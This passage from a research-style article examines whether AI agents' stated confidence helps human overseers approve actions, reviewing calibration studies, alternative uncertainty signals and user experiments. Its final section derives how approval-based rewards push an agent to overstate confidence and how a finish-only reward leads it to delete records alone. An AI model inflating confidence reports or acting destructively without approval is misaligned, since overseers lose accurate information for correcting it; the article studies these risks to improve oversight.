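| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

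All three models were badly overconfident. Of the estimates for tasks that failed, 62% had put the chance of success at 70% or more. Underconfidence was much rarer, with only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks below 30%.

Estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than ordinary estimates made afterwards for all three models, even though the agents had less information. The differences are small, and 100 tasks are too few to establish them. Claude's AUROC of 0.64 before the work has a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.78. The researchers suggest a plausible reason, that a finished change can look convincing even when it is wrong. In one task, an agent tried to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser and failed. The agent that estimated beforehand gave a 45% chance of success, because the setting's exact name would be hard to find without outside documentation. The agent that saw the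 finished code thought the logic seemed sound and gave 82%.

This is a problem for approval requests, because an agent normally writes one just after preparing the action. Before any work starts, a developer could instead ask a fresh copy of the model how likely the agent is to identify duplicate customers correctly.

The confidence estimates were also less accurate than a single fixed number. If GPT-5.2-Codex had reported 35% for every task, its average Brier score (lower is better) would have been 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23. Its best score from estimates made before or after the work was 0.31. A fixed number would also have scored better for the other two models, with 0.17 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.20 against 0.26 for Claude.

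These tasks were very hard, so the degree of overconfidence may be different for routine actions. In the earlier example, where 95% of requests are right, an agent that reported 77% confidence in each would be underconfident. The low AUROCs are more worrying, because a developer can correct estimates that are always too high, but no such correction will show which tasks will fail.

### Doubts that grow during every task

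If agents recognised that they were failing, they could stop and ask for help. The study tested whether they do by collecting estimates of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of their steps. GPT's average estimate fell from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67%, and Claude's from 58% to 17%, which was below its real success rate.

However, confidence fell about as much in tasks that succeeded as in those that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. Claude's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52 as the work went on, while Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64 and GPT's hardly changed. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence fell below 50% would therefore often ask late in a task, whether or not anything was wrong.

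### Asking the agent to look for bugs

All three models were best calibrated when told to look for bugs. In one task, an agent tried to make a library catalogue include an extra identifier in its search results, but its change failed. An ordinary reviewing agent saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewing agent told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

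The bug-search instructions can improve estimates in two ways. They may lower all of the agent's estimates, which improves calibration when most tasks fail, or they may lower its estimates more for failures than for successes. GPT's estimates fell by about 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so they were lower overall but no better at identifying failures. A simple statistical correction of GPT's ordinary estimates gave much better calibration than the bug search. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for successes and 16 for failures, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. This suggests that the instructions helped these two agents tell failures from successes, although both differences could be due to chance.

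The bug search raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. The increase is trivial compared with a deletion that could waste 40 hours, but it would add up if the agent ran the search for every command in a coding session.

Asking several models for ordinary estimates is less promising. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about success on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. A message that "three models expect this to succeed" could therefore falsely reassure an overseer.

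### Four alternatives to asking

An agent's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect because anyone can ask for it. Researchers have also tried to infer confidence from the way the agent works.

One method of predicting errors uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Low probabilities can indicate uncertainty about the action, but they may only reflect a choice of wording. For example, a model might split the probability between "delete" and "remove" when both words would describe the same action.

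A second method has the agent attempt the same task several times and treats agreement between the attempts as confidence. It needs no special access to the model, but each attempt costs money. An agent also can't delete the same records five times, so it would have to work on copies or only propose actions. Attempts at a task are harder to compare than answers to a question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences as well as their meaning. Agreement can also be misleading, because every attempt can make the same mistake, such as using a matching rule that ignores dates of birth.

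Most of the evidence on agreement between repeated attempts comes from models answering questions rather than agents taking actions. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 17 sets of questions. With a moderate number of attempts, agreement was worse than the models' stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Combining the two worked best, even with only two attempts.

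A third method looks for patterns across the whole trajectory. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call theirs Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It calculates 48 features of a run, mostly from token probabilities. They include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how high it is at the beginning and end, and how many steps there are. HTC then estimates the probability of success as

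σ(w · x + b),

where x is the list of features, w gives each feature a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The weights come from past runs whose success or failure is already known.

Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on agents that could write and run code to answer questions. These are the AUROCs for three of their question sets:

| Question set | Stated confidence | Token probabilities, last step | HTC |
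|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

On the expert questions, HTC reduced the average gap between confidence and actual success from 66 percentage points to 3, but AUROC rose only slightly. HTC had probably learned how rarely the agent succeeded, but not much about which answers were right.

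HTC also works less well on unfamiliar kinds of task. After training on the factual questions, it did about as well on multi-step factual questions as a version trained on those. But on the science questions, its AUROC was 0.63 instead of 0.71, and the average gap was 30 points instead of 10. A developer who trained HTC on an agent's web searches therefore shouldn't assume it would work for database deletions.

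A fourth method uses internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it works. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) averages a model's activations at the end of each action and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict success from them. The paper compares the probe with token probabilities and HTC on shell commands, database queries and short Python programs. Across nine combinations of model and task, the average AUROC was 0.55 for token probabilities, 0.70 for HTC and 0.76 for the probe. With the probe, the overseer with 200 requests would review about six of the ten errors, instead of three with token probabilities.

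That is the best result of the four alternatives, but the models had only 6.7 to 14 billion parameters and were far weaker than current commercial agents. Activations also don't always give good predictions. In LEASH, the system that hands computer tasks to a stronger model, the score calculated from activations had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

The table below gives the range of AUROCs for each signal on agents' coding tasks. The figures for stated confidence come from the ordinary and bug-finding estimates in the February study, and the others come from Mammen and colleagues' smaller models, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

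| Signal | What it requires | AUROC on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ordinary access | 0.51–0.64 |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities from the provider | 0.45–0.70 |
| Agreement among attempts | Ordinary access and several attempts | No comparable result |
| Features of the trajectory (HTC) | Token probabilities and past runs with known outcomes | 0.58–0.80 |
| Internal activations (probe) | The model's activations and past runs with known outcomes | 0.65–0.84 |

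Most companies that use a commercial model can't get its activations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary users of the best models can't get token probabilities either, which leaves them with the model's stated confidence. But access varies. Zhang and colleagues got token probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A model's developer could use any of these methods and pass the results to customers.

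### Predicting failure by counting steps

Some methods may look better than they are because failing agents tend to keep going until they run out of steps. Most late steps therefore come from failed runs, so a program that only counted steps would seem to predict failure well.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model could predict its own failures on household tasks, text games and online shopping. Before the model was trained to report confidence, its stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor using only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. In a separate test on household tasks, counting steps predicted failure no better than chance during the first three steps, when a warning would be most useful.

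That test also separated two kinds of prediction that a single AUROC combines. In the first three steps, the same untrained model ranked tasks fairly well by how likely it was to succeed, with an AUROC of 0.83. It was much worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.61, although that figure comes from only 20 tasks. An agent's estimate might therefore reflect the difficulty of matching customer records without indicating whether the agent has matched these particular records correctly, which is what the overseer has to decide.

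Lin and colleagues also compared stated confidence with the step number in an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, which searched for answers to 300 multi-step questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59 and the step number 0.56, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When they repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, its stated probabilities had worse Brier scores than estimates based on the step number alone.

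The Qwen model also went from underconfident to overconfident, with estimates 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Averaging over all steps hid much of this because the errors partly cancelled out. An overseer would have received the most inflated estimates from the runs that had gone on longest.

### The newest models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in April and May 2026. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web searches and files, and from 26 customer-service tasks in the τ-bench benchmark.

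Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination has improved less. It has generally risen on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on the customer-service tasks, setting aside the cases where a model was least confident usually worked no better than setting aside random ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better, and 26 tasks are too few to be sure that the improvement is real.

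An overseer could therefore get an accurate idea of how often a recent agent succeeds, but little help in finding its failures. None of these studies tested the stronger models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released.

Evidence from older models doesn't show that models reliably get better at telling which tasks they can do as they become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. All the models overestimated their success, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Newer Claude models were better at this than older ones, as measured by AUROC, but the researchers found no such trend for GPT or Llama models.

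A model's predictions about its own behaviour may not be specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared three frontier models with six smaller ones on how well they predicted their own behaviour, such as whether they would flatter a user. The frontier models' descriptions of themselves were not reliably more accurate than the smaller models'. The frontier models' predictions about particular test items also matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. If the same is true of errors, an agent may recognise tasks that are hard for AI in general but miss its own weaknesses.

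### Answering questions and changing software

People may expect too much of confidence reports because researchers have tested them mostly on questions. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a small 2026 study, covered 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on school mathematics, general knowledge, questions that invite common misconceptions, and repairs to real software. Confidence helped predict errors on the questions but was little help on the software repairs.

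The author trusts that contrast more than the exact figures, which may not apply to other models or benchmarks. The author also tested agreement among repeated answers, but on only 110 decisions, and considers those results exploratory. Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Still, the contrast is consistent with the low AUROCs of newer models on the harder software tasks in the February study.

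One advantage of software tasks is that an agent can often run the code to check it. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* compared two ways of deciding when a model should correct its own code. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points in 11 of 12 tests when the model relied on signs of uncertainty, but rose by 6 to 26 points when it relied on checks of the code. The study suggests using uncertainty mainly to decide when a more demanding check is worthwhile. In the database example, even weak doubts about the matches could prompt the agent to compare dates of birth.

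### Fifty steps at 99%

Even if an agent could estimate the reliability of each step, an overseer would need to know how likely the whole task is to succeed. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 50 steps of a task right is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%. An agent that believed each step was 99.5% reliable would predict 78%, so an overestimate of half a percentage point per step would become one of about 17 points for the task.

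However, errors are often not independent. Suppose the migration converts 20 tables, and each conversion has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, there is a 36% chance that all 20 are right. But if the only possible mistake is to confuse days with months, and the agent would make it in every table or in none, the chance is 95%.

Lin and colleagues give a simple example with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If both succeed when a coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. Multiplying the probabilities gives 25% in both cases, even though each step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. For any two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

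p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their outcomes. If each step has a 90% chance of success and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 85.5% instead of 81%.

Agents can also notice a failed step and try again, so one error need not ruin the task. It is hard to know in advance how strongly errors depend on each other. Lin and colleagues measured this dependence on chains of questions and found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions.

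Multiplying the steps' probabilities works if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. Agents rarely report those numbers, and the tests above give little reason to trust those numbers if they did. It is simpler to estimate the whole task's chance of success directly and compare those estimates with actual results.

### Using a track record

A developer could also ignore the agent's own estimate and count how often it has been right on similar tasks. In the February study, always reporting each model's actual success rate would have produced better Brier scores than the agents' own estimates. The developer would need that rate in advance, but could estimate it from earlier tasks.

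The earlier example of a deletion request used a track record of 187 correct deletions out of 200, or 93.5%, with a 95% interval from about 89% to 96%. The whole interval is below 98.75%, the point at which reviewing the deletion stops being worthwhile, so the overseer should review it. If the track record were 19 correct deletions out of only 20, the interval would run from about 76% to 99%, and the agent should state in the request how few cases there were.

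Splitting the record can also help an overseer choose between requests, which a single overall rate can't do. Suppose 100 of the 200 earlier jobs had complete dates of birth and the agent got 99 of those jobs right, while the other 100 had missing dates and it got 88 right. Reporting 99% for the first group and 88% for the second would give an AUROC of about 0.73 on those 200 jobs, higher than any of the stated estimates in the February study. These numbers are invented, but they show how a simple fact about a job could be more useful than the agent's confidence.

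Task difficulty can be estimated statistically as well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page covers 134 coding agents and 500 tasks. It uses a model in which

probability of success = σ(agent's ability − task's difficulty).

When the lab hid a fifth of the results, the model predicted them with an AUROC of 0.94. That is far better than agents' own estimates, but the test was much easier, because the model had data on how other agents did on the same tasks and could score well partly by ranking strong agents above weak ones. A developer whose agent is about to migrate a particular company's database won't have results from 133 other agents on that migration, and would have to estimate its difficulty from similar ones.

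Somebody also has to decide which jobs count as similar and find out how they turned out. If staff take months to discover that the agent deleted the wrong customer, the record will count that deletion as correct until then. The record also leaves out deletions that overseers refuse, because those never have an outcome. If overseers refuse the worst requests, the agent will look more reliable than it is.

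A record can also go out of date when the company changes the model. A funding proposal on Manifund, by the developer of a tool that controls agents' permissions, reports a similar problem with confidence thresholds. Across 321,105 answers to questions, confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.57 for Mixtral, where 0.5 is chance. A company that switched to a cheaper model could keep the same threshold and catch far fewer errors without noticing. The developer had not yet tested agents' actions and was asking for money to do so.

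Even an up-to-date record doesn't show the overseer what is unusual about the current job. If the agent has always had a backup from the previous night and today it can't find one, it should say so in the request, despite its 187 correct deletions.

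## Do people decide better when shown uncertainty?

Even a confidence report that identifies an agent's errors is useful only if the overseer acts on it. Researchers have tried many ways of showing people how sure an AI is, mostly in studies where people answered questions with the AI's help. The results look contradictory unless we separate three outcomes: how much people trust the AI, how often they agree with it, and how often they decide correctly.

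### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and agreement by counting how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. For yes-or-no questions, the share of correct decisions is

a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W),

where a is how often the AI is right, R is the share of its right answers that people accept, and W is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. A display that raises R and W equally always raises agreement, but it improves decisions only if the AI is right more than half the time.

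A display can seem to help simply because it leads people to agree more often with an AI that is better at the task than they are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several earlier experiments with this problem. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Persuading people to agree with the AI more often would have improved their results even if they never learned to recognise its mistakes.

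For approval requests, even the share of correct decisions is misleading. If 190 of 200 requests are sound, an overseer who approves everything decides correctly 95% of the time but catches none of the 10 unsound ones. Appropriate reliance means accepting proposals when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, so measuring it takes both R and W. The catch rate (the share of wrong proposals rejected) is 1 − W, and the wrongful refusal rate (the share of right proposals rejected) is 1 − R.

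### Confidence scores and explanations

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed 72 participants profiles from census data and asked them to predict whether the person in each profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Some also saw an accurate figure for how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

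People who saw the AI's confidence figures followed it more when its confidence was above 80%, whereas people who didn't see them followed it about equally often at every level. But seeing the figures didn't make their final answers more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and they did worse than the AI even when it was unsure. They already agreed with most of its confident answers, so following those more often could change few of their decisions. With only nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

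Bansal and colleagues gave 1,626 people an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. On every task, people helped by the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone.

Bansal and colleagues found that people decided no better when shown an explanation of the AI's answer along with its confidence than when shown the confidence alone. The explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Similarly, a persuasive reason for deleting 4,120 records could make an overseer more likely to approve the deletion, whether or not it is a mistake.

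### "I'm not sure, but"

An AI can also express doubt in its wording. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For some participants, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

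| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges improved people's decisions. The improvement with impersonal hedges was smaller and could be due to chance. Judging from the table, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers when these came with first-person hedges, compared with two thirds when there were no hedges, and they accepted about as many of the right answers in both cases. These are rough estimates because the table's percentages come from separate statistical models.

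But the AI was right no more often than a coin flip, so people had a lot to gain from doubting it. Even with first-person hedges, they did no better than people who had no AI. The hedges were random, so they couldn't help people tell which answers were wrong. People who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate on the answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%), which suggests the hedges made them more careful in general. It is hard to know whether that extra care would last through 200 approval requests.

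First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 instead of 3.25. A company that wants people to use its agent therefore has a reason to leave out such hedges.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". An agent that used the last two phrases interchangeably would change how often people checked its work, even when its confidence was the same.

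### One score, a diagram or coloured words

A single score can't show which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They had 192 people answer eight medical questions with an AI that was right on four of them. Everyone saw the same answers and could follow links or search the web before deciding. The researchers divided them equally into four groups:

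- One group saw no uncertainty.
- One saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer.
- One saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- One saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red. These marks came from the model's token probabilities.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
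|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Coloured words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved decisions. The coloured words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but acceptance rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so people did not get better at finding errors. They may have assumed the uncoloured words were confirmed, but the experiment did not test this.

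People who saw the diagram checked less often. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant saw no need to check because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. This is worrying for approval requests, because an overseer may study a diagram of the agent's uncertainty instead of checking with someone else, such as the database administrator.

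A more favourable interpretation is that people with the diagram may have checked less but chosen better when to check. They searched the web more than twice as often when the AI was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%), while people who saw no uncertainty showed no reliable difference. Their decisions were still no more accurate, possibly because the questions were so hard. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the answers wrong.

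These results can't show which level of detail is best in general, because the displays also differed in design and the coloured words were based on a different measure of uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's real scores. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so more accurate scores might have helped.

### Percentages, labels and shaded bands

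In a much larger experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw a percentage (85% or 30%), some a label or speech bubble indicating high or low confidence, and some a list of sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Others saw sources alone or nothing extra.

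The format made little difference. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with a label than with a percentage, but no format reliably changed how accurate they thought the answer was. The stated confidence level had a small effect. Across the formats that showed confidence, people rated answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. The experiment measured only people's impressions, so it doesn't show which format leads to better decisions.

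One reason a confidence percentage may not work as intended is that people interpret it differently. In earlier interviews with eight people, Warren and colleagues found that some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. An overseer who thinks "94%" means "already checked" would review the deletion less carefully because of the number.

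Experts can misread uncertainty too. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom managed wards or helped manage them. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed the likely range of each forecast as a shaded band and had a button that explained how to read it.

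With the bands, participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. They found the days that needed a schedule change about as well as they did without the bands. When asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, they did poorly, averaging 0.31 and 0.38 out of 1. The bands evidently made people less confident without showing them which days needed more care.

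A third version also showed how the previous month's forecasts had turned out. Confidence was higher with this version, at 4.44, but the increase could be due to chance. People scored about 0.95 at finding the days that needed action, so no display could have improved their scores much. On harder tasks, lower confidence might be useful if it led people to check.

### What the overseer can find out

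An accurate warning helps only if the overseer then makes better decisions than the agent. In the earlier example, an agent makes 200 decisions and reports 86% confidence on 50 of them, seven of which are wrong. If the overseer decides those 50 instead and is right 80% of the time, there will be ten errors instead of seven. If the overseer can look something up and be right 95% of the time, there will be two or three.

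The overseer therefore has to know something the agent doesn't, or be able to find it out. Researchers call this complementary knowledge. Zhang and colleagues think accurate confidence figures didn't improve people's predictions because people lacked this knowledge. To provide some, they had told half of the participants that they could see the marital status of each person they were making predictions about and that the AI couldn't. This made little difference, but the AI was almost as accurate without marital status (83%) as with it (84%), so knowing it could have exposed few of the AI's errors. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could look things up, and they searched the web 34.1% of the time when an answer had a first-person hedge, compared with 23.0% when it didn't.

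In the database migration, the overseer can easily resolve some doubts but not others. A five-minute call to the database administrator would settle whether last night's backup exists. If it doesn't, the administrator can make one before the deletion, so the call could remove almost all of the expected loss of 1.2 hours calculated earlier.

Reviewing all 4,120 records at a minute per pair would take the overseer almost 69 hours, longer than the 40 hours needed to repair a wrong deletion. For most pairs, the overseer would also see only the names and addresses that the agent had already compared. A warning that "some matches may be wrong" would be accurate, but the overseer could do little in response except refuse.

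The overseer knows best what they wanted, such as whether to archive the duplicates, and the agent could not replace their answer with any amount of computation.

### Warnings in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an approval request. The experiment used recordings of a person telling GPT-4.1 which puzzle pieces to place. The person could see the target pattern but not the AI's pieces or board. The researchers asked 210 people to take that person's role and decide whether to accept each placement, undo it, question it or give clearer instructions. Each participant saw one of five versions of the same placements.

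In the table, "refusal" covers every response except acceptance, and a d′ of 0 means that people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones.

| What participants saw | Catch rate | Wrongful refusal rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 22% | 21% | 0.0 |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 43% | 21% | 0.6 |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 64% | 26% | 1.0 |
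| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own doubt | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 70% | 35% | 0.9 |

The exact description doubled the catch rate without any mention of uncertainty. The AI's original messages were often vague or simply repeated the instruction. Participants knew which piece the person had asked for, so they could compare an exact description with the request. Likewise, "delete 4,120 records from the live customer table" may help an overseer more than "clean up duplicates, 94% confident".

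Hedges that appeared only on wrong placements raised the catch rate further. The researchers put them on about half of the errors, which they could do only because they knew the right answers. A real agent has to rely on its own uncertainty, which barely predicted errors here. Of the 42 placements hedged on that basis, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all placements. Yet when one of these hedges appeared on a correct placement, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

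Suppose the same rates applied to 200 deletion requests, ten of them errors, where each error takes 40 hours to repair and each wrongful refusal wastes one hour. Compared with the description alone, the well-aimed hedges would save about 83 hours of repairs and waste nine more hours on wrongful refusals. Hedges based on the agent's own doubt would save about 28 hours and waste 35. The second comparison is uncertain because chance could explain the difference in how well people told right from wrong with those hedges and with the description alone.

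Poelitz and colleagues also found that three models, including GPT-5.5, became much less certain when instructions were vague, but only slightly less certain when the board contained pieces similar to the right one. In one test, these similar pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. A customer database can contain similar records too, such as a father and son with the same name and address, so the agent may be most confident about the records it should question.

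### After a confident error

People also learn how much to rely on an agent from what happens after they approve its actions. In their large experiment, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot's answer had been right, then asked again how much they trusted it. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right. It fell by 1.42 if the answer was wrong, and fell further if the chatbot had claimed high confidence. One interviewee, asked to imagine a confident error, said "I would probably not use AI again".

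The researchers measured trust only once after the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly it recovers. But it is possible to calculate how quickly it should. Even a perfectly calibrated agent that reports 95% confidence on each of 200 requests will make about ten confident errors, so one error doesn't prove that its reports are inflated. Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that actions labelled "95%" are right 95% of the time or only 80% of the time. After one error, the chance that the label is inflated becomes

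0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%.

Each later success multiplies the odds that the label is inflated by 0.80/0.95, so it takes about eight successes in a row to return to even odds. A sharp fall in trust followed by a slow recovery can therefore be reasonable.

This works only if the overseer finds out about the error. Chatbot users in the experiment learned the answer within minutes, but a wrong deletion may go unnoticed for months, and the overseer will trust the agent more in the meantime. In an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of an AI's answers more than its stated confidence did. If overseers rarely see the errors, they may learn to trust an agent whose stated confidence is far too high.

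*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes research in which people decided more accurately when an AI seemed more confident than it should have been. This can happen when people reject too much good advice, because exaggerated confidence makes them accept more of it. People overseeing coding agents have the opposite problem of approving too much. Claude Code's users already approve almost all permission prompts, so exaggeration could gain few sound approvals and would give users another reason to approve bad actions.

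### From answering questions to approving actions

Some of these findings probably carry over to approval. People respond even to expressions of doubt that are uninformative, and they interpret percentages in different ways. Both should still happen when people are approving actions. Overseers should also still need knowledge the agent lacks, because without it they can do little with a warning.

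The size of any benefit is much less certain. The AI was wrong on half of the medical questions and nearly two thirds of the puzzle placements, so people had good reason to be suspicious. If only one request in twenty is wrong and a display makes people more suspicious of every request, most of the actions they block as a result will be sound. Sessions were also short, with eight questions in each medical experiment, so people had little time to get used to the hedges or stop reading them.

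The decisions also differ. Someone answering a medical question has to choose yes or no, while an overseer can postpone a deletion until the administrator replies. Being able to wait should make warnings more useful for approvals. But overseers are often busy with another task and want the agent to finish, which should make warnings less useful.

Studies of approval and alarms have not fully answered the question either. People refused more unsafe requests with the Cumulative Consent Ledger, but it showed them an action's history rather than the agent's uncertainty. Likelihood alarms showed graded certainty, but about simulated engines and machines. In the puzzle experiment, participants said what they would do about recorded placements, but their choices had no effect.

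A more direct experiment would give everyone the same approval requests and vary only the uncertainty report. Each person might handle 200 short requests while doing other work, with ten real errors among them. The researchers could compare five versions:

- no uncertainty report
- the agent's own confidence as a percentage
- the same percentages, shuffled so that they no longer match the requests
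- a statement of what the agent doesn't know and who could find out
- an accurate warning on half of the errors, as in the puzzle experiment

The shuffled percentages would show whether people benefit from the information itself or just become more careful when they see any number. The accurate warnings would show how much people could gain if agents were better at recognising their errors. The researchers would need to record how often people caught errors and how often they wrongly refused actions, early and late in the session. They would also need to record how long people took and whether they looked for outside evidence.

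Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers would need about 200 independent decisions about errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 25%. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.2, which Villavicencio and colleagues assumed when planning their experiment, each group would need 560 decisions about errors. If each person reviewed 200 requests and 10 were wrong, that would require 56 people per group and take each person 100 minutes at 30 seconds per request. If only two of the 200 requests were wrong, each group would need about 120 people.

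## Do uncertainty reports stay honest under training?

If such an experiment found a type of report that improved people's decisions, developers would probably train agents to write it, most likely with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, gets a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This training makes reports honest only if honest reports score better than misleading ones.

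### Rewards for finishing and penalties for errors

Suppose training gives an agent one reward for acting alone and being right, another for acting alone and being wrong, and a third for stopping to ask. These three numbers determine how sure the agent has to be before acting alone is its best choice:

| What training rewards | Acts and is right | Acts and is wrong | Asks | Best to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
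| Finished tasks only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Always |
| Avoiding errors only | 0 | −1 | 0 | Only when certain |
| Finished tasks, minus a penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 | Above 75% |
| Saving time in the database example (hours) | 0 | −40 | −0.5 | Above 98.75% |

An agent rewarded only for finishing would delete the 4,120 customer records even if it gave the deletion a 5% chance of being right, because a small chance of a reward is better than none. An agent punished only for errors would ask about every folder rename, and even about a deletion it was 99.9% sure of, so people would again get too many requests to read. Both agents might know exactly how reliable they are, but their rewards give them no reason to use that knowledge.

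A reward for winning approval also affects what the agent writes. Suppose an overseer's chance of approving rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point of stated confidence. The agent gets one point for each approval, minus λ (lambda) times its Brier score, the squared error of its confidence report. If it believes an action has a probability p of being right, it does best by reporting

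q = p + 0.25/λ,

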